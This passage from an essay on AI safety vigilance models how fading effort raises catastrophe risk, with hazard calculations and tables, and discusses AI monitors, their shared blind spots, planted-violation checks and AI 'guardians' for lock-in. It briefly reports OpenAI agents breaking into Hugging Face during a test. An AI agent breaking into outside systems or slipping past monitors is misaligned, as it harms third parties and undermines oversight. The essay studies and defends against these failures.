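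Safety knowledge can also go out of date. A method that detects deception in one model may fail on a more capable one, much as bridge engineers' methods failed on longer spans. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge gained loses its value as models advance, the same pause lowers it only to about 30%.

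Ord is more hopeful about this race. He points out that some work, such as building good institutions, lowers the risk in many later periods, so constant effort could make the risk fall steadily. By the same reasoning, fading effort might slow this decline without reversing it. The total risk would then be smaller than people feared at the start, though larger than it could have been.

Gan's model leaves out complacency because its developer always follows the rules. In practice, safety knowledge protects people only when somebody applies it. OpenAI had left its newest safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

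### Fifty years at 0.1% a year

A simple example with illustrative numbers can show how much fading effort might matter. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and stays there as long as people keep up their effort. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is then about 4.9%.

Now suppose that effort fades and the hazard doubles every ten years. After t years it is 0.001 × 2^(t/10), and adding it up over 50 years gives

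H = 0.001 × (10 / ln 2) × (2^5 − 1) ≈ 0.447.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.447) ≈ 36%.

If people instead restore their effort fully every ten years, the hazard never gets above 0.2%. Each decade adds 0.001 × (10 / ln 2), or about 0.0144, so the total over five decades is 0.072 and the chance of catastrophe is about 7%.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Unless the table gives another figure, the hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years.

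| Assumption | Highest yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Constant effort, but the hazard starts at 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Effort fades for 50 years | 3.2% | 36% |
| Effort fades, and people restore it every 10 years | 0.2% | 7% |
| Effort fades, and people restore it every 20 years | 0.4% | 10% |
| Effort fades more slowly, so the hazard doubles every 20 years | 0.57% | 13% |
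| Effort fades, but the hazard stops rising at four times its starting level | 0.4% | 15% |
| Effort fades, but new safety knowledge halves the hazard every 10 years | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The 36% depends mostly on the assumption that the hazard can keep doubling for half a century, reaching 32 times its starting level. For fading effort alone to cause that rise, the effort must initially have been preventing at least 31/32 of the hazard, or about 97%. If it was preventing only three-quarters, the hazard could rise to at most four times its starting level, and the total would be 15%. More capable models could raise the hazard further, but then complacency would not be the only cause.

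More than half of the accumulated hazard comes in the last ten years. After 25 years, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is about 6.5% with fading effort and 2.5% with constant effort. Either way, a society would probably have had no catastrophe by then, and that record would be almost no evidence of whether its effort was fading or constant. Restoring effort in year 25 would still prevent most of the extra risk, keeping the total over 50 years to about 13%.

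### Smaller incidents might keep people alert

AI developers reported several incidents in 2026 alone, and more capable models will probably cause more of them. If a scare restored vigilance every few years, the hazard would have little time to grow. This is the best reason to expect AI to be managed better than floods. In the example, restoring effort every ten years removes most of the extra risk.

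But scares would not come at regular intervals. If they came at random, once every ten years on average, the total would be about 10% instead of 7%, because the hazard grows most during the occasional long gap. Good safety work would also make scares less frequent, removing the reminders that help keep that work going.

An incident may not restore much caution, as the shuttle's damaged seals and the short-lived emergency money after Ebola showed. Small AI incidents are more likely to help if a rule sets in advance what must happen after each one, as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert does, than if the response depends on people becoming alarmed each time.

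### AI systems could do the watching

AI monitors may escape the human vigilance decrement. Mao notes that the decrement depends on attention and physiology, with "no obvious analogue" in a language model that predicts text one piece at a time. AI might also help people remember why their institution exists, which they struggle to do once the founders have retired.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, takes this idea furthest. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution could store its goals in AI systems and keep exact copies in many places. When it faced an unfamiliar decision, it could consult a fresh copy of the original system, whose values would not have drifted. It could also reset its working systems often, or have many of them vote. Finnveden, Riedel and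 Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if the world's main powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI guardians would be feasible, but does not predict that they will be built. The plan also requires developers to know how to give an AI system the intended goals, which the paper acknowledges is still an unsolved problem. Such guardians therefore cannot protect people while developers are still trying to solve it. Less capable monitors can help in the meantime, but they need watching too.

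Having many copies of an AI vote would help little if they shared a blind spot, as the crews at Minot did. If identical training makes every copy overlook the same kind of violation, and that kind makes up one in 1,000 violations, then about one in 1,000 gets through however many copies vote.

A reliable monitor may also make its overseers complacent, as other reliable automation does, and over ten years they might lose both the habit and the skill of checking. In a simulation by Sahoo, people who delegate more and more decisions to AI lose the ability to contest them within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from assumed equations rather than from any real government. But it is reasonable to worry that people will lose skills they stop using, and Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation on some important decisions even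 if it is slower.

Overseers could also judge a random sample of cases without seeing the monitor's answer, and developers could plant violations that the monitor is known to miss. These checks would still need funding, and a company can lose interest in paying for them and for the monitor, even though the monitor itself does not get tired.

If AI did make an institution very stable, a mistake in its goals could become permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making the institution resist every change except those that people endorse, such as changes approved by a democratic vote. People could then repeal rules that no longer served their purpose, but a complacent majority could also vote to weaken the protections.

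### Catastrophe might come too soon

In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months, and Gan's version puts three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. That would leave no time for a generation of engineers to retire or for budgets to erode. Someone who finds this scenario likely should worry more about the precautions developers take now than about a gradual loss of experience and funding.

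In the 50-year example, fading effort adds about 31 percentage points to the risk. For someone who sees an even chance that the danger will be over within a few years, for better or worse, the expected addition is about 16 points. That is still larger than the 4.9% risk with constant effort, although it relies on the same pessimistic assumption about doubling.

Vigilance can also fail within weeks, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

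Slowing AI down would make long-term vigilance more important. One rule that Gan examines limits the share of computing power that can go to capability research and stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing during that time, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. The extra time helps only if people use it well, and a successful slowdown is also the most likely cause of a long quiet period, when they might stop using it well.

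### People might be right to relax

Quiet years justify some relaxation about AI, as they do about floods. With the same updating formula, a starting estimate of 0.1% a year could be as firm as one catastrophe in 1,000 years of experience (a = 1, b = 1,000) or as loose as a tenth of a catastrophe in 100 (a = 0.1, b = 100). After 25 quiet years, the first estimate falls to

1 / 1,025 ≈ 0.098%,

and the second to

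0.1 / 125 = 0.08%.

The quiet period alone would justify cutting the risk estimate by between 2% and 20%, and by less if the models in use at the end are very different from those at the beginning. To justify halving its safety work, a developer would need other evidence, such as a method that reliably reveals a model's goals.

Polls cannot tell decay from justified relaxation, but these observations could help:

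| What to watch | Sign of decay | Sign of justified relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations planted in logs | Overseers catch fewer each year | They catch as many with less effort |
| Reasons for a cut | Years without harm | A test or method that outsiders have checked |
| Safety limits | Developers loosen them to fit a breach | Developers change them before testing, and publish what would reverse the change |
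| Where the cuts fall | Most safety work at once, after the news moves on | Only the dangers for which the evidence has improved |
| A new kind of model | Checks stay at the reduced level | Checks go back up until developers have tested it |
| Incident reports | Reports fall, but auditors find more unreported incidents | Reports and auditors' findings both fall |

Planted violations are the best of these because they measure performance directly, without anyone having to estimate the hazard. They also don't require many cases. With 100 a year, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% would be about twice the difference that chance typically produces, and a second year of results would make it clearer whether the decline was real. The planted cases would have to be updated to match what new models can do, or a steady catch rate would only show that overseers had learned to recognize old types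 of violations.

The historical cases also suggest roughly when decay would become visible. American preparedness grants to states were 21% lower three years after their peak. If AI safety follows the same course, and nothing as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in happens again, developers will have moved a noticeable share of their new safety staff to other work by the end of 2029. OpenAI would also cut its computing power for monitoring from about 20% of what the monitored models use to perhaps 15%. If the catch rate fell at the same time, that would be strong evidence of decay. Neither change alone would prove it, since monitors may become more efficient.

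Suppose ten years pass without a serious AI scare, but overseers still catch planted violations as often as before, auditors find few unreported incidents, and developers still stop work when an alarm sounds. That would be strong evidence against the claim that quiet years reduce vigilance, even if most of the public had stopped worrying about AI.
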